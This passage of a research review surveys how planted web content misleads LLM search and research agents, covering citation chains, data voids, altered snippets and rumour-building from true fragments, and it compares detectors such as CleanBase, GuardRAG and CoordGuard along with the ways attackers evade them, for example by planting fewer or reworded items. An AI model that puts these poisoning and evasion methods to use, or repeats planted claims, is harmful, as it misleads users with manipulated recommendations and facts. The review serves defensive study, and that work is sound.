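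The comparison between synthetic consensus and the citation chain is fairer, since both replaced the top three results. Most of the models were more likely to recommend the product after reading the chain, even though a careful reader should find it the weaker evidence, because the review and the forum post both openly rely on the same page. The chain combines agreement with an authoritative source, and Chen and colleagues suspect that most models need such a source before they will recommend an unfamiliar name.

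The success rate of citation chains also varied by subject, from 65.7% on consumer technology and 42.0% on law to 23.1% on health and 18.2% on finance.

### Silent shifts

A success rate counts only answers that recommend the product. To find smaller effects, Chen and colleagues had the judge model rate every answer from 0 (matches a reference answer) to 1 (fully adopts the attacker's claim). They then subtracted the rating of the same model's answer to the same question without planted pages. A silent shift is a failed attack that still raised the rating by at least 0.3. On this scale, a neutral mention of the product rates about 0.25, and presenting it as one reasonable option among several rates about 0.5.

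Across all models, 183 of the 2,973 failed attacks were silent shifts. They made up 15.0% of failures for citation chains, 9.6% for forged authority and 8.8% for synthetic consensus. Hidden text and misleading snippets hardly ever worked, and silent shifts made up less than 3% of their failures, which is a rough estimate of how often such shifts happen by chance. Adding the silent shifts to the 459 outright successes would raise the share of attacks with some visible effect from 13.4% to 18.7%.

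Finance had the fewest outright successes of the four subjects but the most silent shifts, 75 of the 183. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that never recommended an attacker's product, yet it had eight silent shifts in its 264 attacked cases. But in most failed attacks, the planted pages changed little. The average rating rose by only 0.014, and four models became slightly more cautious than without an attack.

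All these figures assume that the attacker's pages already rank at or near the top of the search results. On the open web, they would have to outrank established pages, and SearchGEO does not measure how often that happens. The ratings also depend heavily on one model, GPT-5.4-mini, which drafted the planted pages, judged the answers and was one of the 13 models tested. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's answers again, and the two judges agreed completely. They also had Claude rewrite a sample of the planted pages, which changed at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's 308 results. But GPT-5.4-mini resisted nearly every attack regardless of which model wrote the pages, so the second check provides little evidence about the models that were easier to mislead.

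### Agreement among the agents themselves

Asking several agents and trusting the majority answer is not a safeguard if they all read the same poisoned sources. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a test in which every document in the context was poisoned. Three models from different companies agreed at a rate of 0.96 and were wrong 99% of the time. This is an extreme case, but whenever models share evidence, their agreement reflects how consistent that evidence is, and consistent evidence can be false.

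Planted items can mislead an agent without stating the false conclusion. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), the attacker selected and ordered truthful fragments about six news events to hint at rumours. After the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, for example, some posts placed a police officer at the scene early on and others reported his death. The agents concluded that he was the first victim, which none of the posts established. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the 1,090 rumours tested.

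Hu and colleagues then added a review stage. Five agents wrote separate reports on the posts before learning which rumour was being tested. The final decision came from either a majority vote or a judge model with access to the posts and all five reports. Both methods still accepted more than half of the rumours. In the *Charlie Hebdo* example, the five agents were unanimous and the judge reached the same verdict. The judge sometimes overruled the majority, as when it rejected a claim about the religious conversion of a gunman in Ottawa that four of the five agents had accepted.

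## The view that a few well-placed items are enough

In Lu and Zhang's forecasting experiment, a single planted article had more than half the effect of ten. This is hard to explain if the attack works through agreement between planted items, because a single article has no others to agree with. A rival view is that the attack works when the agent reads the planted text and little else in its context contradicts it. If both conditions hold, one item may be enough, and most of a large campaign is wasted effort.

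Zhang and colleagues separate reach from persuasion with a simple product:

chance of a mention = chance of exposure × chance of a mention given exposure

Exposure means that a search returned the altered page to the agent. A mention means that the finished report names whatever the attacker is promoting. No report in the experiments contained the name without exposure, so the probability of a mention is the probability of exposure multiplied by the probability of a mention given exposure.

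### Pages that keep coming back

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker hardly needs to know an agent's queries, because different queries on one topic lead to the same pages. Their 176 questions fell into 11 topic groups, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription, choosing antivirus software or finding brunch, each with many rewordings of similar requests. They called a user-generated page "recurring" if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions in the same group.

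By this measure, 163 pages recurred for the agent STORM, 54 for its relative Co-STORM and 40 for OmniThink. STORM's count is highest partly because it retrieves about 28 pages per question, compared with 12 or 13 for Co-STORM and six for OmniThink. Every agent had recurring pages in at least ten of the 11 groups. These agents all used the same search service, and 37 pages recurred for both STORM and Co-STORM. Outsiders cannot observe Gemini Deep Research's searches, but its citations included 102 recurring pages. It cited one of them, a video about cancelling Comcast's Xfinity service, 19 times.

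The number of recurring pages depends heavily on the topic. STORM had 48 on cancelling Comcast but only one on weight-loss supplements. Zhang and colleagues suspect that sites such as those of health authorities fill the results for supplements. They chose topics on which people value advice from other users, so pages probably recur less often for questions in general.

### One page or three

Zhang and colleagues tested an attack without publishing anything by putting software between the agents and the search service. Whenever a search returned a chosen page, the software added about 13 words to the page's snippet, recommending a made-up product or business. They first did this for the user-generated page that each agent retrieved most often in a topic group, and then for the top three.

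| Agent | Pages altered | Exposure | Mentions among exposed runs | Mentions among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 1 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | 3 | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 1 | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | 3 | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 1 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | 3 | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |

A few words on one page put an invented name into 22% to 37% of all reports, and two more pages added 9 to 11 percentage points. For OmniThink, most of that gain came from exposure. In relative terms, exposure rose by 37% and the mention rate among exposed runs rose by 10%, compared with 15% and 8% for STORM. The agent's queries and the search engine's ranking vary between runs, so any one page is sometimes missing from the results, and a second or third page reaches some of the runs that the first one misses.

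Co-STORM is the exception, because its exposure rose by only 9% while its mention rate among exposed runs rose by 22%. With three altered pages, an exposed run can contain the planted text more than once. This test cannot show whether repetition made the text more convincing, as the agreement view predicts, or only gave the agent more chances to pick it up.

The extra pages also added less reach than one might expect. If three pages each came up with probability *q*, independently of one another, the chance of retrieving at least one would be:

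exposure = 1 − (1 − *q*)³

For Co-STORM, *q* is 0.606 and the formula gives 94%, far above the measured 66%. The second and third pages come up less often than the first, and probably for many of the same questions. Zhang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who writes across a whole forum instead of on chosen pages. Co-STORM's exposure was almost unchanged at 67%. OmniThink's rose to 86%, but only 20% of its reports named the product, slightly fewer than with one altered page. STORM was the only agent whose reports named the product more often under the forum-wide attack than with three altered pages, at 51%.

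An attacker's text reaches the agent less often when users' questions are more varied. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave Co-STORM 460 questions about medical supplements, adapted from Reddit posts. Text promoting an invented supplement reached the agent in only 21.5% of runs, about a third of the rate in the main test. When the text did reach the agent, 46.5% of the reports named the supplement, close to the earlier 50.6%. The overall rate fell to 10% almost entirely because the text reached the agent less often.

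Real attackers would probably achieve lower exposure rates than these. Zhang and colleagues chose their targets from the agents' own retrieval logs, but an outsider would have to guess from ordinary searches. A real comment must also survive moderation long enough for a search engine to index it. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues did not attack the commercial products, because that would have meant publishing false claims on the live web.

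### A small share of the text

The 13 planted words make up a large part of a search snippet, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the three-page test with whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long. The planted passage was about 130 words, which amounted to 0.5% of everything STORM retrieved, 0.6% for Co-STORM and 3.9% for OmniThink. The reports still named the product in 40.6% of exposed runs for STORM, 52.5% for Co-STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink. These rates are 9 to 12 points lower than in the three-page snippet test, even though the planted passage was ten times as long, so full pages weaken the attack but fall far short of stopping it.

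A list of recommendations isn't an average, so the average-shift formula doesn't apply to it. Under that formula, a poison share of 1% should move a result by 1% of the gap between planted and honest values. But a list can include a planted product alongside the others, and honest pages don't contain evidence against a product that doesn't exist. The measure is also lenient, since it counts a report that only mentions the product the same as one that ranks it first.

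The agents accepted some made-up products more readily than others. With one altered page, between 45% and 100% of exposed reports named a made-up roadside-assistance service, depending on the agent. For a made-up cryptocurrency, the highest rate was 30%, and STORM's reports never named the currency. Zhang and colleagues guess that models are more cautious about unknown cryptocurrencies. There were only 176 questions across 11 topics, so each percentage comes from few runs.

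### Data voids

No other sources contradict claims about a made-up product, because nobody else has written about it. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" for this situation. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to search terms for which relevant material is limited, non-existent or deeply problematic. Far more people search for "basketball" than for "underwater basket weaving", and far more has been written about basketball. On an obscure topic like the second, whatever someone publishes can dominate the search results.

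If no honest document addresses a question, one planted document gives a poison share of 100%, and adding 19 more doesn't raise it. If ten honest documents address the question, the attacker needs 11 planted ones for a majority.

In February 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain demonstrated a data void with one blog post, a test he describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He ranked technology journalists by hot dog eating skill on his little-visited personal website, put himself first, and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. A second post praised invented traffic police for their hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for the subject during the interview, Google's AI summary named two of the officers.

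In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) systematically tested the weakness behind Germain's joke example, using the live web. They invented 56 harmless claims in business, health, law, politics and technology, and checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing on each. They then published one page per claim. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, and got 504 answers. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer used the page's content or listed its address.

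The overall success rate was 31%, but it depended heavily on where the page was:

| Website | Successful answers |
|---|---|
| Established site | 56% |
| New site that Google had indexed | 29% |
| New site left for search engines to discover | 0% |

How Guerra and colleagues wrote the pages mattered much less. Most pages had features that earlier research associates with being cited by AI systems, such as statistics and references, while ten had none. Any difference between the two groups was too small to detect, and the analysis rules out a doubling or halving of the odds. This is good evidence that placement decides the outcome, at least where nothing competes with the page. Pages tied to a recent news event did best, and pages that answered questions that assumed a conspiracy did worst.

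Of the 504 answers, 149 used a page's content and so counted as successes, but 40 of these included a warning, for instance that no other source confirmed the claim. The other 109, or 22% of all answers, passed on an invented claim without any caution. Sceptical questions led to more warnings than neutral ones, but they did not reliably keep the page out of the answer.

Data voids have limited reach because few people ask about them. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, Google's data show a flat line for searches on Germain's topic. Guerra and colleagues assume that someone has already prompted the user to ask, perhaps in a parents' forum or a chat group. But an ordinary question can occasionally lead to a data void too. Smithsonian Magazine describes bixonimania, a disease that the Swedish medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her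 team invented. ChatGPT could suggest it to people who only described sore, itchy eyes.

### When honest sources compete

Those who think numbers matter can reply that success on an uncontested question is weak evidence about contested ones. In a void, the first planted item is the only evidence, so the result can't show whether ten items would work better than one against competing sources. Guerra and colleagues leave the comparison with well-covered topics open, because success varied so much between voids that comparing different topics would be misleading, and because planting false claims about something like vaccines would raise further ethical problems. They did tie one nonsensical claim to a heavily covered story, the Epstein files, and it succeeded in only 11% of answers.

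The sequel to Germain's test also suggests that one post can be enough when no other pages cover the subject, but not when several contradict it. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival article that ranked herself first, but the AI went on naming Germain. Germain told Scientific American that the most likely reason was that other pages repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article, even though that article said the claim was untrue. He also expects AI systems to do well on common knowledge, such as Plato's main ideas, where a huge number of sources agree.

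The vendor blog Dataiads describes a marketer's test with an invented deodorant brand. ChatGPT named the brand in all four answers to two narrowly worded questions, but an established brand stayed dominant on 13 common ones. Claude and Gemini never named the invented brand. The test produced very few answers, and a company blog is a weak source, but the pattern fits the idea that competition makes answers to more popular questions harder to manipulate.

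Competition from honest sources may protect an agent mainly by keeping the planted item out of its context. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that the marketing agency Fractl made up a company and presented it to AI models alongside real competitors, and that in many cases the models recommended it. However, a model can recommend one more company without rejecting anything the honest sources say. It has to choose between the planted item and the honest sources only when they contradict each other.

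Zhan and colleagues tested such contradictions with 150 real-world claims already labelled true or false. Five agents searched for evidence, with up to five planted passages in every ten, and gave a verdict. The error rate is the share of verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases where the agent declined to decide. It was 7.9% with no planted passages, 40.2% with one in ten, 55.8% with three in ten and 57.9% with five in ten. The first planted passage added 32 percentage points, the next two together added 16, and the last two together added 2.

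A simple count of sources doesn't easily explain this, because nine genuine passages should outweigh one planted passage. But as with Lu and Zhang's news articles, some of the genuine passages may not address the claim at all. The levelling-off is also an average across models that responded differently. Extra planted passages kept raising DeepSeek-V3's error rate, from 35% to 51% to 66%, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 29% to 43% and then fell to 36%. Qwen2.5's was already 71% with one planted passage.

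Wording affected the results too. Planted passages were most effective in the neutral style of a news agency, which produced errors in 54.8% of verdicts, compared with 42.4% for a formal style full of citations and 36.9% for informal rumour. Zhan and colleagues take this as a sign that training has led models to discount openly persuasive text but not plain statements. Honest writers who hedge may be at a disadvantage. When Zhan and colleagues changed only how certain a passage sounded, the agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims in cautious wording and 6.8% in confident wording, though the whole difference came from two of the five agents.

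All five models date from 2024. Zhan and colleagues later repeated the test with newer models at a poison share of 50%, and the average error rate fell from 58.4% to 42.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 26.3%, and GPT-5.2 reached 39.1%. They did not repeat the 10% and 30% conditions, so it is unclear whether a single passage still causes most of the harm.

A single false article did even more harm in an experiment where several independent articles supported the true claims. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that no model could answer from memory. They asked 587 questions ten times each, with and without one false article at the top of the first search results. The agents could search and read without limit.

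| Model | Correct answers, normal search | Correct answers, one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The models, which date from 2024 and 2025, did hardly any more searching when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.6 searches and page reads per question with the article and 6.5 without it. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers. In a small comparison, people using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it, so the evidence was sufficient for a careful reader.

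A model that counted independent sources would have given the true answer here, and these models mostly did not. But the true articles had less of an advantage than their number suggests. No single one contained the complete answer, so an agent had to piece it together from several pages. Shah and Ozgur wrote each false article for the subject of the question, so the agent could take a detailed false answer from the first result. Because they tested the false article only in the top position, the experiment can't separate the advantage of ranking first from that of offering a ready-made answer.

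## The view that a campaign can be detected in the aggregate

Checking items one at a time cannot identify planted items that match honest ones. Some researchers therefore look for signs of a campaign across many items, so that the planted ones can be removed before the model reads them. An attacker who writes ten articles for one purpose is likely to publish them close together, on the same narrow subject and with the same conclusion. Articles by unconnected, honest authors seldom share all three features.

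### Why checks on single items fail

The usual check measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Some early attacks used software to search for strings of words that a retriever would rank highly. These strings were garbled, so a filter could discard them for their high perplexity. Attackers can now have a language model write fluent text instead.

Zhang and colleagues compared 300 forum and wiki snippets containing their planted recommendations with 300 honest snippets of similar length. They tested three measures of fluency and scored each by the probability that it ranks a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measures scored 0.675, 0.650 and 0.615, but only when higher fluency counted as more suspicious. Planted snippets were on average more fluent than honest ones, so a filter against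 surprising text would tend to discard honest snippets first.

A filter can also discard text that is too predictable. In their forecasting study, Lu and Zhang measured a median perplexity of 2.9 for planted articles and 8.9 for genuine news. A cutoff that removed 5% of the genuine news also removed every planted article. But when the planted articles were written in a different style, the same cutoff caught only 31% of them, and the rest flipped 67% of eligible forecasts, compared with 75% without a filter. Such filters will also remove more honest text as honest authors start using the same writing tools. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of English Wikipedia articles already contain AI-generated text.

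Detectors built to find hidden instructions do no better. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on the PoisonedRAG texts in six document collections. DataSentinel missed 98.4% of the planted texts on average, while PromptGuard missed 35.6% and wrongly flagged 27.9% of the honest documents. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences, and found that methods for detecting poisoned entries had a negligible effect on most attacks.

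An agent could instead use a language model to check every page it retrieves. This would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61% for the three research agents that Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech attacked. A smaller purpose-built classifier would need less compute, but training it requires a collection of labelled planted and genuine posts, and none exists.

Checking the finished report is no easier. Zhang and colleagues compared each poisoned report with the one the same agent wrote on the same question without an attack. The average similarity was 0.86 to 0.89, where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 for pairs of clean reports on the same topic. The comparison somewhat favours the attacker, because the clean pairs answered different questions and would be expected to differ more. It still shows that a poisoned report doesn't stand out from other reports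 on its topic. A real user also wouldn't have a clean version to compare it with.

### How small differences add up

The planted snippets in the Cornell Tech test scored about half a standard deviation below the honest ones on perplexity. That gap is far too small to sort snippets one by one, but an average over many snippets varies much less than individual scores do.

Suppose that an attacker planted a share ε of *n* items, and that each planted item differs from honest ones by δ standard deviations on some measure. The average of the whole set then moves by ε × δ. If the items are independent, the average of *n* honest ones typically fluctuates by 1/√*n*. Dividing the movement by the fluctuation gives the test statistic:

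z ≈ ε × δ × √*n*

Statisticians commonly start to take a result seriously at a z of 2 or 3. With a poison share of 10% and a difference of half a standard deviation, the statistic grows as follows:

| Items in the set | Planted items | z |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 |

A search engine or review site that holds all 10,000 items would almost certainly detect this campaign, but an agent that reads only ten pages could not.

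But a larger set helps only if it contains more of the campaign. For a fixed number *k* of planted items, the share is *k*/*n* and the formula becomes z ≈ *k*δ/√*n*, so every additional honest item weakens the signal. Lu and Zhang's five planted articles among 17.4 million would give a z of 0.0006 at the same δ. For the ten articles that reached the model, of which 41% were planted, z would be 0.65. The defender needs a set in which the planted items are numerous and also make up a large share, such as every article about Tether's reserves from the past month. The operator of a search index can assemble such a set for any topic, but an agent has only the results of its own searches.

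### Knowing that a set is contaminated but not by what

An average is a poor tool when very few items differ, even if they differ by more. A better one goes back to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed judging the whole body of tests by comparing the number of significant results with the number that chance would produce, and called this "higher criticism":

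HC(α) = √*n* × (fraction significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

For the psychologist, the statistic is −0.43, whereas a real effect should give 2 or more. A defender would treat each review's suspicion score as a test, and count a review as significant at the 5% level if only 5% of honest reviews score as high. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended the idea by calculating the statistic at every level up to a chosen limit and taking the largest value. The defender then doesn't need to guess how many items are planted or how far they stand out.

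In one simulated set of a million items, 1,000 had scores about two standard deviations too high. A score that high is unremarkable on its own, since some 20,000 of the honest items reach it by chance. The average over the whole set gives a z of only about 2. The shift is easier to detect among items that score above four standard deviations. Chance would put about 32 honest items there, and the shifted group adds about 25 more. A count of 57 instead of 32 is strong evidence that something is wrong with the set. But the defender still can't tell which items are to blame, because more than half of those 57 are honest and some 975 of the 1,000 shifted items score below that threshold.

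How rare and how faint can a campaign be before no test can find it? The mathematician Yuri Ingster worked out the limit, now called the detection boundary, and Donoho and Jin proved that their statistic reaches it. Write the planted share as *n*^(−β) and the size of the shift as √(2*r* log *n*), with the natural logarithm. As *n* grows, a test can separate clean sets from contaminated ones almost without error if *r* exceeds

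- β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between ¾ and 1.

Below the boundary, even the best possible test does hardly better than guessing. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2014) divided the area above the boundary into two regions. Where the planted items are fairly common or stand out strongly, a defender can detect the contamination and pick out individual planted items. Closer to the boundary, a defender can tell that items have been planted but not which ones.

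For a set of 10,000 items, the formula implies that 40 planted items must each stand out by about 1.4 standard deviations, and ten by about 2.1. Five articles among 17.4 million would each have to stand out by about 4.0, and an article that unusual would no longer look harmless on its own. These figures are rough because the theory describes very large sets. Donoho and Jin warn that the numbers required near the boundary can become enormous, and they leave open whether the uses they suggest, such as early detection of a biological attack, are realistic.

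In *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, Cai and Wu (2012) extended the theory beyond bell-shaped data by deriving the boundary for a much wider family of distributions. The theory still assumes that we know how honest items behave. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out this assumption and tries to do without it.

### Looking for a shared direction

Another family of tests needs no suspicion score. These tests use the numbers that retrieval systems assign to each text to represent its meaning. There are typically 768 per text, which makes each text a point in a space of 768 dimensions. If each number averages zero across honest texts, has a standard deviation of 1 and varies independently of the others, an honest text typically lies √768, or about 27.7, from the centre, because many small deviations add up.

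An attacker can place planted texts exactly 27.7 from the centre, where a check on distance finds nothing odd. Suppose that 5% of the texts are planted and all lie in the same direction. The average of the set moves by 0.05 × 27.7, or about 1.4, which is small beside the ordinary distance of 27.7. The spread of the set changes much more. Along the planted direction, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) rises from 1 to

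1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 768 ≈ 37

The defender does not know the direction in advance but can calculate it from the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. The direction of greatest variance is the matrix's leading eigenvector. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, a 2016 paper on averaging contaminated data, turned this into a procedure. If no direction has an unusually large variance, the defender accepts the average. Otherwise, the defender removes the points that lie far out in the direction of greatest variance and starts again. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains that this is safe because, in a direction where outliers have greatly increased the variance, most of the extreme points are outliers. In 2018, a method called spectral signatures used the same idea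 to find training examples that an attacker had planted to give a model a hidden trigger.

An agent with only ten texts can't detect a campaign this way. Ten points span only nine directions around their average, so the total variance of 768 is spread over those nine, at about 85 each, and a campaign that produced a variance of 37 would go unnoticed. A search index has enough texts, but they don't vary equally in every direction. Thousands of similar match reports about a cup final, for example, would raise the variance in much the same way as a campaign. An attacker could also divide the planted texts among five unrelated directions. The variance would then rise to only about 8.6 in each, but the attack would be weaker, because the average would move by 0.6 instead of 1.4.

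### Timing, accounts and wording

Besides the text of each post, review sites and social networks have records of when it arrived, which account wrote it, how old the account is and what else the account has posted. An agent usually sees little of this.

A burst of reviews can be a sign of a campaign, but it can also happen by chance. If a laptop normally gets two reviews a day, independently of one another, the chance of ten or more on a given day is about one in 20,000. A shop with 10,000 such products would still see this about every other day. A discount or a television programme can also cause a burst, and an attacker can avoid one by spreading ten reviews over several weeks.

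Links between accounts can be much stronger evidence. On a site with 10,000 products and 100,000 reviewers who each reviewed ten products at random, about 430 pairs of reviewers would have three products in common by chance, but a group of five with the same three in common would almost never occur. Detectors of review spam therefore commonly look for groups of accounts that have reviewed several of the same products, and score each group on how close together its reviews appeared, how similar the wording is and how far the ratings differ from everyone else's. Many real shoppers buy the same bestsellers, so a detector has to give less weight to popular products. An attacker can avoid the test by using each account only once, but must then create many accounts and give each a believable history.

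Having the data does not guarantee that anyone looks at it. Zhang and colleagues describe a single editor who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history for the Chinese Wikipedia. Wikipedia publishes every account's list of edits, yet the hoax went undetected for more than a decade, until 2022.

### Tests on retrieval systems

Several studies from 2026 look for groups among the documents themselves. The CleanBase method of Jin and colleagues scans a whole collection before anyone asks a question. It links each document to the ten most similar ones and keeps only links whose similarity is at least 2.5 standard deviations above the average for all links. It then flags every set of three or more documents that are all linked to one another. In one collection, removing the flagged documents cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 97% to 6%. Across six collections, the method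 missed an average of 5.7% of that attack's texts. Across the same collections, it missed an average of 34.2% in a version of the attack that tailors each text to the retriever without making the texts resemble one another.

GuardRAG, by Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), filters documents after retrieval. It fetches ten documents instead of five, drops near-duplicates and sorts the rest into clusters of similar texts. Among clusters of three or more documents, it deletes the one that scores highest on a combination of size, similarity to the question and similarity among its members. In 862 of 900 test cases, all the planted documents fell into the same cluster. With five planted documents per question and Llama-2-13B, an older Meta model, GuardRAG cut the attack success rate on one set of questions from 77% to 6%.

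Both studies rely heavily on texts made by PoisonedRAG's method. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, point out that such texts resemble one another partly because each contains a component that gets it retrieved for the same question. For their own benchmark, they had a model write six differently worded passages in support of each false answer. A filter for overlapping vocabulary caught every group of near-copies and none of the reworded groups. Comparing meanings caught many of the reworded groups, at a cost:

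| Similarity needed for a flag | Reworded groups caught | Honest pairs on one topic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The last column counts pairs, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of passages. Twenty honest passages on one topic form 190 pairs, so the middle setting would flag three or four of those pairs.

*Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026) reports the most informative test, because it measures the harm to honest answers at each setting. For each question, three planted passages made the same false claim in different words and competed with honest passages for five places in a small model's context. At least one planted passage got in for 94.1% of the questions, and all three did for 52.9%.

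Their detector, CoordGuard, compares every pair among the five passages. It multiplies the two passages' similarity to each other by the less relevant passage's similarity to the question, so a pair scores highly only if both passages are on topic. The detector groups pairs that score far above the typical pair and rates each group by its tightness, relevance and size. One version always deletes the top-rated group, while the other deletes it only if its rating exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues set that threshold so that about 10% of searches without poisoned passages would trigger a deletion.

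| Defence | Attack success when a planted passage got in | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| Always delete the top group | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| Delete only above the threshold | 32.5% | 30.8% |

Always deleting stops most attacks, but the system then does little better than the model without any documents, which answered 15.5% of the questions correctly. The threshold preserves most of the accuracy but triggers on only 51% of the attacked questions. Li and colleagues tried seven ways of representing the texts. The probability that an attacked search was rated higher than an honest one ranged from 0.657 to 0.740, hardly better than the results of the fluency tests on single snippets.

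Deletion also usually doesn't restore the correct answer. Always deleting the top group corrected 21% of the answers that the attack had corrupted, left 12% repeating the attacker's claim and changed 61% to some other answer. Replacing the deleted passages with lower-ranked ones raised the correct share to 40%, but in that setting the lower-ranked passages could not have been planted.

Still, the detector does find something real, because deleting the same number of passages at random left the attack success rate at almost 50%. But it may be detecting closeness to the question more than agreement. When Li and colleagues planted three passages that each supported a different wrong answer, a group still formed for 94% of the questions. They say the method checks for coordination, not whether the passages are true.

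### When honest sources suddenly agree

All these methods compare a set with what honest items normally look like, and small errors in that baseline matter more as the set grows. In the example with 10,000 items, the campaign moved the average by 0.05 standard deviations. If the defender's estimate of the honest average is off by the same amount, a clean set also gives a z of 5. With a million items, an error of 0.005 is enough to produce that z. Tastes, writing tools and the mix of topics change over time, so a baseline from last year could easily be off by that much.

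Honest items also influence one another, because reviewers read earlier reviews and reporters follow the same story. The formula for z treats them as independent. If the correlation between any two honest items is just 0.01, the average of 10,000 of them fluctuates ten times as much as the formula predicts, and z falls from 5 to 0.5.

Breaking news is the hardest case, since a real event produces many articles within hours, on one subject and with one conclusion. True reports that a bank has run out of money would look very much like a campaign. None of the tests on retrieval systems used breaking news, but Jiao and colleagues tested something similar by adding honest passages that said the same thing in different words. GuardRAG treated them as a campaign, deleted 35.6% of the honest documents and gave 72% correct answers instead of 90%. Exact copies didn't cause this problem, because the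 method had already reduced them to one.

Li and colleagues found the same failure in ordinary questions. In 80% of the cases where CoordGuard turned a right answer into a wrong one, the group it deleted contained the only passages supporting the right answer. The damage depends on how the honest evidence is distributed. On questions that require combining facts from different articles, always deleting the top group lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points.

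### How attackers adapt

An attacker who knows about a group detector can make the items less alike. Dividing five passages into two groups did not help against GuardRAG, and the attack success rate stayed at 6%. An attacker who could test candidate passages against the defence and keep the least conspicuous ones reached 23%, compared with 77% against an undefended system. When CoordGuard's attacker selected passages in this way, success rose from 18% to 22%. Less coordinated passages raised it to 29%. None of these attackers could optimise the whole attack against the whole defence, which Li and colleagues leave to future work.

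Varying the planted passages doesn't always make an attack less effective. When Lee and Kim gave a model six planted passages and four genuine ones, it produced the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time when the planted passages were near-copies and 22.8% of the time when they were reworded. Rewording made the passages both harder to filter and more persuasive.

The simplest way for an attacker to adapt to group detection is to plant fewer items. A lone item belongs to no group, and if a few well-placed items are enough, an attacker loses little by planting only one. Li and colleagues tested this by varying the number of planted passages while keeping the question and the honest evidence fixed. Without a defence, one passage succeeded 48% of the time and three succeeded 58% of the time. When CoordGuard always deleted the top group, one passage succeeded 21% of the time and three succeeded 8%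 of the time. Group detection therefore gives attackers a reason to prefer small campaigns. This weakens some attacks but does little to stop a single comment on a frequently retrieved page.

### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if campaigns are rare. Suppose attackers target one topic in 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of campaigns and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean topics. Among 100,000 topics, it finds 90 of the 100 campaigns but also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean topics. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

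Current detectors are much less accurate than that. CoordGuard's threshold version triggered on 51% of attacked questions and 10% of honest ones. If attackers targeted one question in 1,000, about 0.5% of its alarms would be real. On a collection of 2.68 million honest documents, CleanBase wrongly flagged 1.8%, or about 48,000 documents. It caught about 450 of the 500 planted ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged documents was planted. Jin and colleagues found that deleting all the flagged documents hardly affected the system's answers, because other documents in the collection repeated most of the information. On an obscure subject with only a few honest pages, the deletions might remove information that appears nowhere else in the collection.

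A second signal would improve these odds. The hypothetical detector's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 90, and a second alarm with the same ratio would raise the probability of a campaign from 8% to 89% if the two were independent on clean topics. Similar wording and a burst of posts are not independent, because breaking news causes both. A shared history between the accounts would be a better second signal, because breaking news would not create one. Monitoring topics where campaigns are common would also improve the odds. If one topic in 20 is under attack, as might be true of some dietary supplements, 83% of the same detector's alarms are real.

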